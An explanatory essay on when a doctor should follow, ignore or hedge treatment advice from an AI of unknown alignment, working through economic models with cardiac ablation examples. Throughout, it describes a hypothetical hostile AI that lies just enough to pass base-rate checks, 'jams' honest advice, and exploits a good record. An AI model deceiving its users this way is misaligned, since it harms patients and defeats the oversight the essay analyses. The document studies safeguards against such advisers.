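# When to follow, ignore or split treatment advice from an AI that may be misaligned

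## The treatment choice and the AI whose aims are unknown

An AI system is *aligned* with the people it serves when it gives the advice that is best for them, and *misaligned* when it pursues some other aim. The difference can be hard to see because users often cannot check how the system reached a recommendation. They therefore have to decide how much weight to give its advice. This problem arises in hiring, lending and security screening. Medicine is a convenient example because a treatment that helps one patient can harm another.

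Cardiac ablation, for example, destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop an irregular heartbeat. Doctors currently recommend it based on the patient's age, the burden of arrhythmia and a few other summary statistics. An AI with access to much more data, such as the timing of the arrhythmias and the patient's diet and recent travel, might predict far better who will benefit. But a misaligned AI could use the same data to recommend the procedure for the wrong patients.

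The example comes from an economics paper, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), which examines how much discretion a decision-maker should give an AI of unknown alignment. Another economics paper, *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), studies how to combine such an AI's advice with what the decision-maker already knows. The June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* changes the original model in ways that alter some of the answers.

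### Payoffs, threshold and default action

Fudenberg and Liang score the decision patient by patient. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not. Not treating is worth 0, whether or not the procedure would have helped, so every score is relative to doing nothing. A doctor who fails to treat a patient who would have benefited loses the possible +1 but receives no further penalty.

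Let q be the probability that a particular patient benefits. The expected payoff from treating is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1,

which is above zero exactly when q is above 1/2. This is the treatment threshold. It sits at one half only because the two stakes are equal. If a successful treatment is worth b and an unneeded one costs h, treating pays when q is above h / (b + h). A doctor who thinks an unneeded ablation three times as bad as a needed one is good should want a probability above 3/4. Equal stakes are clearly a simplification for a heart procedure, though not one on which much hangs: Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, show that their main results carry over to unequal stakes, with some changes in which patient groups come first.

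Often the doctor does not know q for any individual, only the base rate p, which is the share of a patient group that benefits, taken from past data. The doctor then can't tell the patients in the group apart, so the best single action is to treat everyone if p is above 1/2 and no one otherwise. This default action has a payoff per patient of max(0, 2p − 1). The default is to treat no one in a group where 40% benefit, for a payoff of 0, and everyone in a group where 70% benefit, for a payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

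A doctor who knew exactly who benefits would treat only those patients, for a payoff of p. Advice can therefore add at most the difference between p and the default payoff, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is 0.4 in the 40% group, 0.3 in the 70% group, and only 0.05 in a group where 95% benefit.

Advice produces this gain only when it moves individual patients' estimated chance of benefit across the threshold. Suppose an AI correctly sorts the 40% group into patients with a 45% chance of benefit and patients with a 35% chance. Both chances are below the threshold, so the doctor would still treat nobody and the information would have no value.

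### One adviser or two

Two versions of the problem are easy to confuse. In the single-adviser version, the doctor receives one recommendation from an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. In the two-adviser version, the doctor receives advice from both an aligned AI and a misaligned AI, but isn't told which is which.

The main models all have a single adviser. In Fudenberg and Liang's 2025 paper, that adviser is either an aligned AI or a misaligned AI, and the decision-maker sees only one report. Fudenberg and Liang describe the model as "a game with three players" because they count the decision-maker and each possible AI as separate players. Dworczak and Smolin's model also has one adviser, who is truthful with a known probability.

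A doctor with two AI advisers can see whether they disagree, but a doctor with one can only check its reports against the base rate, which the doctor knows. If 40% of a group of patients need an ablation, for example, the doctor would know that a report of 90% was false. Most of the harm in these models comes from false reports that pass this check.

### Best case, worst case and the weight between them

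The 2025 paper opens with an example of how such a report works. A treatment helps 40% of a population. The doctor gives the AI one extra attribute, which splits the population into two subgroups, one with 40% of the people and the other with 60%. The doctor does not know how the attribute relates to benefit. The AI reports the chance of benefit in each subgroup, and the doctor treats every subgroup whose reported chance is at least 50%.

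In the best case, the attribute picks out exactly the patients who benefit, and the AI reports this truthfully. The doctor treats only those patients, who are 40% of the total, for a payoff of 0.4. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative but the AI lies. It reports a zero chance of benefit in the 40% subgroup, where everybody would benefit, and a two-thirds chance in the 60% subgroup, where nobody would. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the base rate and the doctor cannot detect the lie. The doctor treats the 60% subgroup, for a payoff of −0.6.

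These two numbers are the best-case and worst-case payoffs of the doctor's policy. They depend on two unknowns, the AI's aim and the facts about the attribute, which both favour the doctor in the best case and are both against the doctor in the worst case.

To compare policies, the doctor needs one number from the two. Fudenberg and Liang take a weighted sum:

a × (best-case payoff) + (1 − a) × (worst-case payoff).

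The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the *alignment weight*. With a = 0.8, sharing the attribute in the example scores 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, which is above the default payoff of 0. With a = 0.5, sharing it scores −0.10, so the doctor would do better to withhold it.

The rule is the Hurwicz criterion, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for a purpose unrelated to advisers. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes it as a rule for people who have too little evidence to assign probabilities. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, similarly pose the problem as a choice among actions whose consequences depend on an unknown state of nature. The Hurwicz criterion is one of many rules that use only the best and worst outcomes. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020)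 points out, the weights could also vary with the size of the gap between the two. The weakness of all such rules is that they give two policies with the same extremes the same score, even if one does much worse in nearly every case in between.

In the original interpretation, a measures the decision-maker's attitude, something like optimism. A newer interpretation treats a as the probability that the AI is aligned. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) offer this as one interpretation, and Dworczak and Smolin adopt it outright.

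The two readings give different results in the ablation example. Suppose the AI is aligned with probability 0.8, but the attribute is unrelated to benefit. An aligned AI would report that 40% of each subgroup would benefit, and the doctor would treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. A misaligned AI could still persuade the doctor to treat the subgroup containing 60% of patients, of whom 40% would benefit, for a payoff of −0.12. The expected payoff is then 0.2 × (−0.12), or about −0.02, well below the 0.20 that the formula gave. The formula assumes that the facts are favourable whenever the AI is aligned, which isn't guaranteed. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge in the 2026 version that they tie these uncertainties together, and they leave separating them to future work.

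Dworczak and Smolin's model does not have this difficulty. Its decision-maker knows how informative the adviser's signals are and is uncertain only about what a misaligned adviser would say. In that model *a* is a probability, but in Fudenberg and Liang's it is safer to treat *a* as a decision weight, which a high probability of alignment should raise but does not determine.

The papers also define α differently. In Fudenberg and Liang's 2025 version, α is the weight on the worst case, while in Dworczak and Smolin's paper it is the probability that the AI is aligned. A high α therefore means caution in the first paper and confidence in the AI in the second. Fudenberg and Liang's 2026 version uses η for the weight on the worst case and α for the loss from an unneeded treatment.

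| Quantity | Common symbol | Fudenberg and Liang, 2025 | Fudenberg and Liang, 2026 | Dworczak and Smolin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI being aligned | a | 1 − α | 1 − η | α |
| Weight on the AI being misaligned | 1 − a | α | η | 1 − α |
| Base rate, or prior chance of benefit | p | p with a subgroup label | p with a group label | μ₀ |

In the 2025 version, the AI reports probabilities, and the doctor's only safeguard is choosing which attributes to hand over. In the 2026 revision, the doctor fixes in advance what share of each group to treat, and the AI chooses which patients fill that quota. The doctor can also limit how informative the AI's inputs are. With a quota of 40% in the example, the worst an AI can do is fill it only with patients who do not benefit, for a payoff of −0.4 instead of −0.6. Fudenberg and Liang show that the new arrangement never leaves the decision-maker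 worse off than the old one, because a misaligned AI can no longer inflate the number of people treated.

### Why a misaligned AI is not just an inaccurate one

Doctors already use tests and risk scores that are sometimes wrong, but misalignment is a different problem from inaccuracy. Better data usually makes an inaccurate system more accurate. It can make a misaligned system more harmful, because the data that would identify whom to treat also identifies whom to mistreat (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026).

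An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 40 of 100 patients would benefit from treatment, and there is a fixed quota of 40 treatments. If the AI's inputs carry no information about who would benefit, 16 of the 40 treated patients benefit on average, whoever the AI picks. In a second case, the inputs sort the patients into 40 with a 70% chance of benefit and 60 with a 20% chance. In a third, the inputs identify everyone who would benefit.

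| What the AI's inputs reveal | Total payoff, aligned AI | Total payoff, hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8 | −8 |
| A 70% subgroup and a 20% subgroup | +16 | −24 |
| Exactly who benefits | +40 | −40 |

The figure for an honest AI that makes random mistakes is between −8 and the figure for an aligned AI. Better inputs raise the honest AI's figure but lower the hostile AI's. At the top of the table, where neither AI has any useful information, alignment makes no difference.

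"Hostile" here means an AI that tries to make the patients' outcome as bad as possible. Dworczak and Smolin assume the worst because the decision-maker cannot rule out any particular output from a misaligned system, and they say explicitly that this is different from believing that the system is out to do harm. Fudenberg and Liang add that a misaligned AI need not be malicious, conscious or deceptive. For example, a system would be misaligned if it learned to maximise some measurable stand-in for health that did not always match health itself. Such an AI is *biased*, meaning that its own aim only sometimes conflicts with the patients' interest. The hostile AI is a limiting case that puts a limit on how much damage a biased one could do.

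*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also separates aim from accuracy. It makes delegation depend on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and what kinds of problem it can reach and solve. On that analysis, delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, however accurate the AI is.

Experiments can test whether real systems fail as consistently as these models assume. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, and split the errors into *bias* (the same mistake recurs) and *variance* (the mistakes differ between runs). Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. Hägele and colleagues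 conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If that is right, a hostile AI is too pessimistic a picture of most failures, and asking the same system several times would catch many of them. But the models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The measure is also a share of total error, so a rising share of variance does not show that consistent error has become rare. Consistent error can also have causes other than misalignment, since a model that learned a false fact will repeat it every time without any aim behind it. The doctor is worried about the consistent error that does have an aim behind it, and repeated questions will not average that out.

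### Trust, distrust and hedging

A doctor who cannot determine the AI's aims can choose among three broad policies. *Trust* means letting the AI choose freely who gets treatment, which Fudenberg and Liang (2026) call reliance. *Distrust* means ignoring the AI and taking the default action. *Hedging* covers everything in between, where the AI's advice affects only some patients, only some groups, or only how strongly the doctor acts.

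## The case for trust: follow the AI when it is probably aligned

The best argument for following an AI is how much the doctor gives up by ignoring it. In a group of 100 patients of whom 30 would benefit from an ablation, the default action scores 0, while following an aligned AI that correctly identifies everyone who would benefit scores 30, or p per patient, where p is the proportion who would benefit. No rule based only on the base rate can match this, because on average only 30% of the patients it selects would benefit.

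People already rely on advisers whose aims differ from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives the example of investors who use a financial adviser despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence outweighs the conflict of interest. A hostile AI is much worse than an expensive adviser. The probability of alignment needed to justify following the AI depends partly on whether the doctor can control how many patients it treats.

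In most of what follows, the AI knows exactly who benefits. The only doubt is then about the AI's aim, so the doctor can read the alignment weight a as the probability that the AI is aligned.

### If the AI can recommend any number of treatments

A hostile AI with a free hand treats every patient who would not benefit and withholds treatment from every patient who would. The patients it treats are a share 1 − p of the group, so the payoff is −(1 − p). Following an AI that is aligned with probability a therefore has an expected payoff of

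a × p − (1 − a) × (1 − p) = a + p − 1.

Following the AI earns more than the default action when a exceeds the larger of p and 1 − p. When p is at most 1/2, the default earns 0, and following earns more if a is above 1 − p. When p is above 1/2, the default earns 2p − 1, and following earns more if a is above p.

For the group with p = 0.3, the threshold for a is 0.7. Following the AI has an expected payoff of −0.10 per patient at a = 0.6 and +0.10 at a = 0.8. In a group where 80% benefit, the default is to treat everyone, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 per patient. Following the AI has an expected payoff of a − 0.2, so it beats the default only when a is above 0.8. Compared with this default, a hostile AI does harm only by withholding the procedure from patients who would benefit, since the 20% it wrongly treats would have had the procedure anyway.

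Applying Bayes' rule to one patient at a time gives the same thresholds. Suppose p = 0.3 and a = 0.6, and the AI recommends treating a particular patient. Out of 100 patients, an aligned AI would recommend treating the 30 who benefit, and a hostile AI would recommend treating the other 70. Weighting these counts by the probability of each type of AI gives 0.6 × 30 = 18 and 0.4 × 70 = 28, so the patient benefits with probability 18/46, or 39%. The recommendation raises the estimate from 30% but not above 50%, so the doctor still should not treat. At a = 0.8, the probability of benefit is 63%, so the doctor should treat.

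By the same reasoning, a recommendation to treat is worth obeying only if a is above 1 − p, and a recommendation not to treat only if a is above p. Following the AI means obeying whichever recommendation it gives, so the threshold for a is the larger of p and 1 − p.

This makes trust much easier to justify in some groups than in others. If half the patients in a group benefit, the AI only has to be more likely aligned than not, but if 1% benefit, the probability a that it is aligned has to be above 0.99. A doctor who wants to follow the AI in every conceivable group needs to be almost certain of its alignment. Handing over only one particular kind of decision requires less certainty. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* shows that this can be rational even when the agent's values differ significantly from one's own.

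### Why the answer is all or nothing

Dworczak and Smolin prove a more general result, which also covers an AI that is only partly informed. For each patient, the AI's honest estimate of the chance of benefit implies an expected payoff from treating, which is positive for some patients and negative for others. Two averages over the whole group are enough to describe the AI's information:

- G, the gain per patient from treating everyone whose expected payoff is positive. An aligned AI earns this.
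- L, the loss per patient from treating everyone whose expected payoff is negative. A hostile AI inflicts this.

The theorem is that the doctor should follow all of the AI's advice when

a > max(L, G) / (L + G)

and none of it when a is lower. With a fully informed AI, each patient who benefits adds 1 to the total gain and each other patient adds 1 to the total loss. So G = p and L = 1 − p, their sum is 1, and the formula reduces to the larger of p and 1 − p.

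The less an AI knows about which patients will benefit, the more likely it must be to be aligned before following it is worthwhile. Suppose that in the 40% group, the AI can only distinguish 40 patients with a 70% chance of benefit from 60 with a 20% chance. Treating one of the first 40 is worth 0.4 on average, and treating one of the others is worth −0.6. So G = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and L = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the threshold is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, compared with 0.6 if the AI had full information.

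Better information lowers the threshold for following the AI, even though it also makes a hostile AI more dangerous. G − L is the payoff from treating everyone, which depends only on the base rate, so extra information raises G and L by the same amount. That favours following the AI as long as it is more likely aligned than not. When the information is too weak to move any patient across the treatment threshold, either G or L is zero and the formula gives 1, so no degree of confidence justifies following the AI.

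Partial trust, such as following the AI half the time or acting only on its most confident recommendations, doesn't help a doctor who is close to the threshold. Dworczak and Smolin's proof shows why. A policy assigns a probability of treatment to every message the AI might send, and a hostile AI can send any message that an aligned AI could. It sends the message with the highest probability of treatment for patients whom treatment would harm, and the one with the lowest for patients who would benefit. The damage therefore depends only on those two probabilities. Once they are fixed, the doctor gains nothing by responding to honest messages with any probability in between.

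So a policy comes down to two numbers: y, the probability of treating when the advice favours treatment, and x, the probability of treating when it does not, with x no greater than y. The expected payoff is

y × (aG − (1 − a)L) + x × ((1 − a)G − aL).

The possible pairs of x and y form a triangle whose corners are treating nobody (x = y = 0), treating everybody (x = y = 1) and following the AI (x = 0, y = 1). Because the payoff is linear in x and y, one of the corners is always at least as good as any other point in the triangle. For example, at p = 0.3 and a = 0.8, following the AI has a payoff of 0.10, treating nobody has a payoff of 0, and tossing a coin to choose between them has a payoff of 0.05.

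The theorem assumes that the doctor has only two actions and knows nothing about individual patients beyond what the AI provides. With finer choices, such as a dose, the best rule can be to follow moderate advice and soften extreme advice. The theorem also implies that the threshold is at least one half, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. An unconstrained AI is therefore never worth following if it is more likely hostile than aligned.

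### If the doctor fixes the number of treatments

Now suppose the doctor requires the AI to treat exactly 30 of the 100 patients in the group with p = 0.3. An aligned AI would have treated 30 anyway, so the payoff is still 0.3 per patient. A hostile AI can now treat only 30 of the 70 patients who would not benefit, so the payoff is −0.3 per patient instead of −0.7. The expected payoff from following the AI is now 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a), which is positive whenever a is above 1/2.

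In the 2026 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang call these two outcomes best and worst targeting. Best targeting gives the treatments to the patients who benefit, for a payoff of p. Worst targeting gives them first to the patients who do not. Its payoff is −p when p is at most 1/2, but 3p − 2 when p is higher, because there are then too few such patients to use up the treatments. With 80 treatments and only 20 patients who would not benefit, even a hostile AI has to give 60 treatments to patients who benefit, so the payoff is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Following the AI earns 0.8a + 0.4(1 − a), which is above the default of 0.6 when a is above 1/2, the same threshold as before.

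| Base rate p | Default payoff | Aligned AI | Hostile AI, any number | Hostile AI, number held to p | Threshold for a, any number | Threshold for a, number held to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Fudenberg and Liang express this as a frontier, the set of worst-case and best-case payoff pairs in which neither payoff can rise without the other falling. At p = 0.3, one end of the frontier is ignoring the AI, which gives the doctor 0 in both cases, and the other is following it, which gives −0.3 in the worst case and 0.3 in the best. They prove that, when nothing restricts the AI's information, the frontier is a straight line of slope −1, so raising the best-case payoff by one unit lowers the worst-case payoff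 by one unit.

In a group where the default is to treat nobody, each treatment that the doctor lets the AI assign gains 1 if the AI is aligned and loses 1 if it is hostile. In a group where the default is to treat everybody, the AI in effect assigns exemptions. Each exemption gains 1 if the AI is aligned, because it spares a patient a useless procedure, and loses 1 if the AI is hostile, because it denies a patient a useful one. If a is the probability that the AI is aligned, the expected gain from each treatment or exemption is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. This is positive in every group when a is above 1/2 and negative in every group when a is below 1/2, so the doctor should either follow the AI fully or ignore it.

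In the 2025 version, which does not fix the number of treatments, this result holds only for groups in which fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the patients benefit. Suppose an attribute splits a group of 100 patients with p = 0.3 into 30 and 70. A hostile AI cannot get the 70 treated, because it would have to report that at least 35 of them benefit, and the doctor knows that only 30 people in the whole group do. With p = 0.4 and a split of 40 and 60, as in that paper's opening example, the AI can tell such a lie, because it has to report only 30 of the 60 as benefiting and 40 people in the whole group do. Fudenberg and Liang find that in these more balanced groups the frontier bends, and a hedge between trust and distrust can be the best choice.

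The figure of 1/2 comes from the equal stakes. When p is at most 1/2 and the doctor fixes the number of treatments at p, a patient whom the AI picks benefits with probability exactly a. The doctor should follow the AI if a is above the ordinary treatment threshold. If an unneeded ablation is three times as bad as a needed one is good, that threshold is 3/4. (With a free hand, the AI in the 30% group would need a to be above 7/8.)

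Unequal stakes can also favour following the AI. In the 80% group with the same three-to-one stakes, the default is still to treat everyone, and the AI chooses 20 patients to leave out. Sparing a patient an unneeded ablation gains 3 and wrongly withholding one loses 1, so following the AI is better than the default whenever a is above 1/4.

### What counting treatments is worth

Fixing the number of treatments can help the doctor as much as a large increase in confidence that the AI is aligned. At p = 0.3 and a = 0.6, following an AI that chooses how many patients to treat loses 0.10 per patient, while following one held to 30 treatments gains 0.06. Without the limit, the probability of alignment, a, would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.76 for the doctor to gain 0.06.

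In general, the limit adds (1 − a) × |1 − 2p| to the payoff from following. It adds the most when p is near 0 or 1, because without it a hostile AI could reverse the treatment of nearly everyone. At p = 1/2 it adds nothing, because a hostile AI would treat half the group anyway.

The number of treatments is also far easier to check than an AI's aims. A hospital could count ablations without knowing how the AI chose the patients. Fudenberg and Liang note that overall rates are often easier to observe than whether individual decisions are correct, and that employment and lending regulators already use group-level selection and denial rates to decide what to investigate.

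The check has to count the right thing, though. Suppose the doctor checks only that the AI's reported probabilities average to the base rate. In the 30% group, a hostile AI that reports on each patient separately can assign a 50% chance of benefit to 60 patients who would not benefit, and zero to everyone else. The average is 30%, and a doctor who treats at 50% or above treats all 60. The threshold for following the AI is then 2/3, only slightly lower than the 0.7 that applies with no check.

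The limit also depends on an accurate base rate. If the doctor allows 30 treatments but only 20 patients would benefit, even an aligned AI has to treat 10 patients who would not. The average gain per patient from an aligned AI is then 0.1, while the average loss from a hostile one is still 0.3, so the threshold rises to 3/4. Underestimating the base rate does less harm. If 40 patients would benefit and the doctor allows only 30 treatments, the doctor misses some of the gain but the threshold stays at 1/2. Cutting the number of treatments further would not lower the threshold, because the possible gain and the possible loss shrink together.

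### If the doctor cannot estimate a

One objection to all these thresholds is that nobody knows whether a is 0.6 or 0.9. The AI's record is the natural evidence, but a good record can mislead. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, but in some situations it benefits from exploiting that reputation. Years of sound advice on routine cases might therefore lead users to overestimate a for the cases where the most is at stake.

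But the doctor needs to know only which side of the threshold a is on. Suppose the doctor knows only that a is between 0.6 and 0.9. If the number of treatments is held to p and the stakes are equal, following is right across that range in every group. If the number isn't held to p, following is right across the range in a group where half benefit, but wrong across the range in a group where 5% benefit. The exact value of a then changes the decision only in groups with a base rate between 10% and 40% or between 60% and 90%.

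The 30% group is one of these, and a mistake there leads to a large loss. Following an AI that can recommend treatment for any number of patients loses 0.10 per patient if a is really 0.6, while ignoring it gives up 0.20 if a is really 0.9. Fixing the number of treatments greatly reduces the loss from overconfidence. If a is only 0.4, a doctor who followed the AI loses 0.06 per patient when the number is fixed and 0.30 when it isn't.

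The objection still holds when the doctor cannot tell whether the AI is more likely to be aligned than hostile. In that case, fixing the number of treatments limits the loss, but it cannot make following the AI a good bet if the stakes are equal.

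## The case for distrust: ignore the AI and treat by base rates

A doctor who has no idea whether the AI is aligned still knows the base rate and can act on it alone. The payoff from this default action does not depend on the alignment weight a, on how much the AI knows or on what it recommends.

Ignoring the AI is the only policy whose result doesn't depend on the AI's aim. If the doctor trusts the AI or hedges in any way, its advice changes at least some treatments, so its aim affects the result. Fudenberg and Liang call the outcome of ignoring the AI the distrust point, where the best-case and worst-case payoffs are equal. A doctor who settles for it doesn't need to estimate a or have a theory of how a misaligned AI would behave. Sobel (2019) writes in *Lying and Deception in Games* that a receiver who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it.

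The guarantee covers only harm caused by the AI. A doctor who ignores the AI but thinks that 60% of a group benefit when only 40% do will treat everyone and lose 0.2 per patient.

A safe policy could still be wasteful, so the case for distrust also depends on the doctor losing little by ignoring the advice. When the AI is more likely to be hostile than aligned, the doctor often loses nothing by ignoring it.

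### Why doing the opposite fails

Suppose p = 0.3 and a = 0.4. Following an AI that can recommend any number of treatments then has an expected payoff of −0.3 per patient. Since the AI is probably hostile, the doctor might consider doing the opposite of what it recommends.

Doing the opposite of what the AI advises would make some sense if a hostile AI reversed every recommendation, because its advice would still be informative. By Bayes' rule, the patients it advised against treating would have a 39% chance (18/46) of benefiting, and the patients it recommended treating would have a 22% chance (12/54). Both chances are below 50%, but a doctor who considers the benefit of a needed ablation to be twice the harm of an unneeded one has a treatment threshold of 1/3. That doctor should treat the patients the AI advised against treating.

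But a hostile AI could lie only some of the time. Suppose it never recommends treatment for patients who would benefit, and recommends it for a random two thirds of those who would not. An aligned AI gives correct advice about everyone, as before.

| Advice | Patients who benefit | Patients who do not | Chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | 0.6 × 2/3 × 70 = 28 | 12/40 = 30% |
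| Do not treat | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 1/3 × 70 = 42 | 18/60 = 30% |

Whatever the AI recommends, the patient's chance of benefit is still the 30% that the doctor already knew. Dworczak and Smolin call this *jamming*. The hostile AI sends just enough false messages to cancel the true ones that an aligned AI would have sent. A doctor who treats the patients the AI advised against treating is in effect treating 60 patients at random, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 per patient in the group.

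Inverting the AI's advice fails because the hostile AI gives correct advice about some patients. To cancel the honest messages, it has to make false recommendations for a share a/(1 − a) of those who would not benefit. At a = 0.2 that share is a quarter, so the hostile AI gives correct advice about the other three quarters. When a is above 1/2, the share would have to exceed 100%, so even an AI that lied about every patient could not cancel the honest messages. This is where the figure of one half comes from.

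If a hostile AI knew that the doctor planned to do the opposite of its advice, it could do even more damage by always telling the truth. An aligned AI also tells the truth, so the doctor would treat the 70 wrong patients and lose 0.7 per patient, whatever the value of a.

No rule for using the AI's messages can guarantee more than the default, because none does better than the default against a jamming AI. Dworczak and Smolin also show that, with finitely many possible messages, the best guarantee is the same whether the doctor must fix a rule in advance or first learns how the hostile AI will lie.

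The argument holds as long as the doctor cannot rule out that the AI tunes its lies this exactly to p and a, even if that seems far-fetched. Evidence about how the AI behaves could let the doctor rule it out. Sobel points out that lies can still convey information if the listener fully anticipates them, because the labels on messages are arbitrary. A doctor who knew that an AI reversed every recommendation would find it as useful as an aligned one. But to invert the advice, the doctor must know how the AI lies, and believing that it probably lies is not enough.

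The doctor can also make jamming harder by limiting the number of treatments. In the example, the hostile AI has to recommend about 47 patients who would not benefit. If the doctor limits it to 30 recommendations in total, a recommended patient's chance of benefit rises to 12/(12 + 18), or 40%. That is still below the treatment threshold with equal stakes, so the doctor should treat nobody. However, Fudenberg and Liang show that combining a quota with restricted inputs can make some reliance worthwhile even when a is below 1/2.

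### How aligned an AI must be to have any value

Dworczak and Smolin define *minimal viable alignment* as the highest a at which a misaligned AI can jam every message. At or below that level, the AI's advice is worthless for any decision. Above it, the advice has value in at least some decisions, including all those where any change in the doctor's beliefs is worth something.

A patient either benefits or doesn't, so there are two possible states. With two states, minimal viable alignment is always 1/2, provided the AI has some information. Giving the doctor more actions doesn't lower it, so even a doctor who can vary the dose gains nothing from the AI at a = 0.4. An AI above 1/2 isn't always useful, though. If the doctor can only treat or not treat, and can't limit the number of treatments, the AI is useful in the 30% group only when a is above 0.7.

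With more than two states, the level can be much lower. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N states it lies between 1/N and 1/2.

Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely conditions, A, B or C, each with its own drug. The right drug is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Without advice, any choice of drug is right a third of the time. A fully informed AI, which is aligned with probability a = 0.4, then names the condition. An aligned AI is always right, so a doctor who follows the advice is right at least 40% of the time, even if a hostile AI is always wrong. This is better than a third, so the advice is worth having even though the AI is probably hostile.

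To jam the messages here, the AI would have to name the true condition exactly a third of the time overall, which is no better than a guess. There is a 40% chance that the AI is aligned and names the true condition, so the overall rate can't fall below 40%, whatever the hostile AI says. At a = 0.2, the hostile AI can jam the messages by naming the true condition one time in six, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 1/3. With ten equally likely conditions, a fully informed AI would be worth consulting in a problem like this at any a above 1/10.

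Minimal viable alignment depends on what the AI knows as well as on the number of states. If the AI can only tell condition A from the other two, it has two possible honest reports, and the level is again 1/2. In general, suppose the AI has K possible honest reports, each a set of probabilities for the states. If none of these sets is a weighted sum of the others (allowing negative weights), minimal viable alignment is 1/K.

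The level rises again when the AI's possible reports mirror one another. Suppose the AI sometimes finds evidence that raises the probability of A to 2/3, and equally often finds evidence that rules A out, leaving B and C at 1/2 each. The same holds for B and for C. A hostile AI can report "A is likely" when it has ruled A out, and report that A is ruled out when A is likely. At a = 1/2, a doctor who hears "A is likely" has to average 2/3 and 0, which gives 1/3. B and C also average 1/3, so the report is worthless. Dworczak and Smolin give a more general example in which the AI's possible beliefs are spread symmetrically around a central point, and the level is 1/2 for any number of states.

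The required value of *a* also depends on the payoffs. If a wrong drug did as much harm as the right one did good, a 40% chance of being right would not justify prescribing any drug, and the AI in the three-condition example would be useless until *a* passed 1/2. With only two actions, the requirement never falls below 1/2, whatever the number of states. The low figures are therefore relevant to a doctor choosing among several treatments, but not to one deciding whether to perform an ablation.

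### When no information could change the decision

Ignoring the AI can be right even if it is almost certainly aligned, because advice has no value if it doesn't move any patient across the treatment threshold.

Suppose the doctor knows that the inputs cannot put any patient's chance of benefit below 20% or above 45%. Fudenberg and Liang call such limits success-probability bounds. In the 30% group, the most informative inputs within these bounds would sort 100 patients into 40 with a 45% chance and 60 with a 20% chance, so even an aligned AI would recommend treating nobody.

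Letting the AI assign treatments can only make things worse. With a quota of 30, an aligned AI would choose from the 40 better candidates and lose 3 in total, while a hostile AI would choose from the other 60 and lose 18. Fudenberg and Liang prove that whenever both bounds lie on the same side of 1/2, the frontier shrinks to the distrust point. The same applies when the default is to treat everybody. If every patient has at least a 60% chance of benefit, each patient the AI leaves untreated loses at least 0.2 on average.

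Whether an AI falls into this category depends on the stakes as well as its inputs. Inputs that can't raise anyone above 70% are useless with the three-to-one stakes that put the treatment threshold at 3/4, but they could be valuable with equal stakes.

The weak point is that the doctor may not know the bounds. In Fudenberg and Liang's model the doctor sets them by choosing the inputs, but they note that AI systems can find patterns that the people deploying them cannot verify. Heart scans that doctors consider uninformative might predict the outcome of an ablation quite well. A doctor who underestimated the scans and ignored the AI would miss a benefit but would not be exposed to the AI's lies.

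### What distrust costs patients

In the 30% group, if a doctor ignores an AI that turns out to be aligned, 30 of every 100 patients go without a procedure that would have helped them. The payoff of 0 does not include this loss. *Regret* measures it as the gap between what a policy achieves and what a better-informed benchmark would have achieved. If the benchmark is a doctor who knows the AI's aim, the regret from distrust is 0 when the AI is hostile and 0.3 per patient when it is aligned.

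Critics of medical caution about AI argue that failing to use it can be wrong. An opinion article in MedCity News (2025) warns health-care leaders that failing to use AI could be an "error of omission" for which they may be liable. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, argues that withholding generative AI from low- and middle-income countries will soon be as hard to defend as withholding any other life-saving treatment. Vota cites the shortage of doctors there and a Microsoft diagnostic system that was four times as accurate as physicians.

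A shortage of doctors strengthens the case for following the AI, because ignoring it gives up all of its benefit when nobody can examine the patient, whereas a doctor's examination would provide some of that benefit. But the shortage also means that the person most likely to notice bad advice is missing, and accuracy on test cases does not show that a system is aligned.

The law is not settled in the critics' favour either. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that under English law a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to defer to a statistically superior system, partly because a better average can hide systematic harm to minority groups. A duty to use or follow the system would also require institutional endorsement and enough transparency for the doctor to make an informed judgment. But Berz also quotes a 2019 prediction by Froomkin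 and colleagues that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are demonstrably superior, and English courts have already questioned doctors' failure to use available diagnostic technology.

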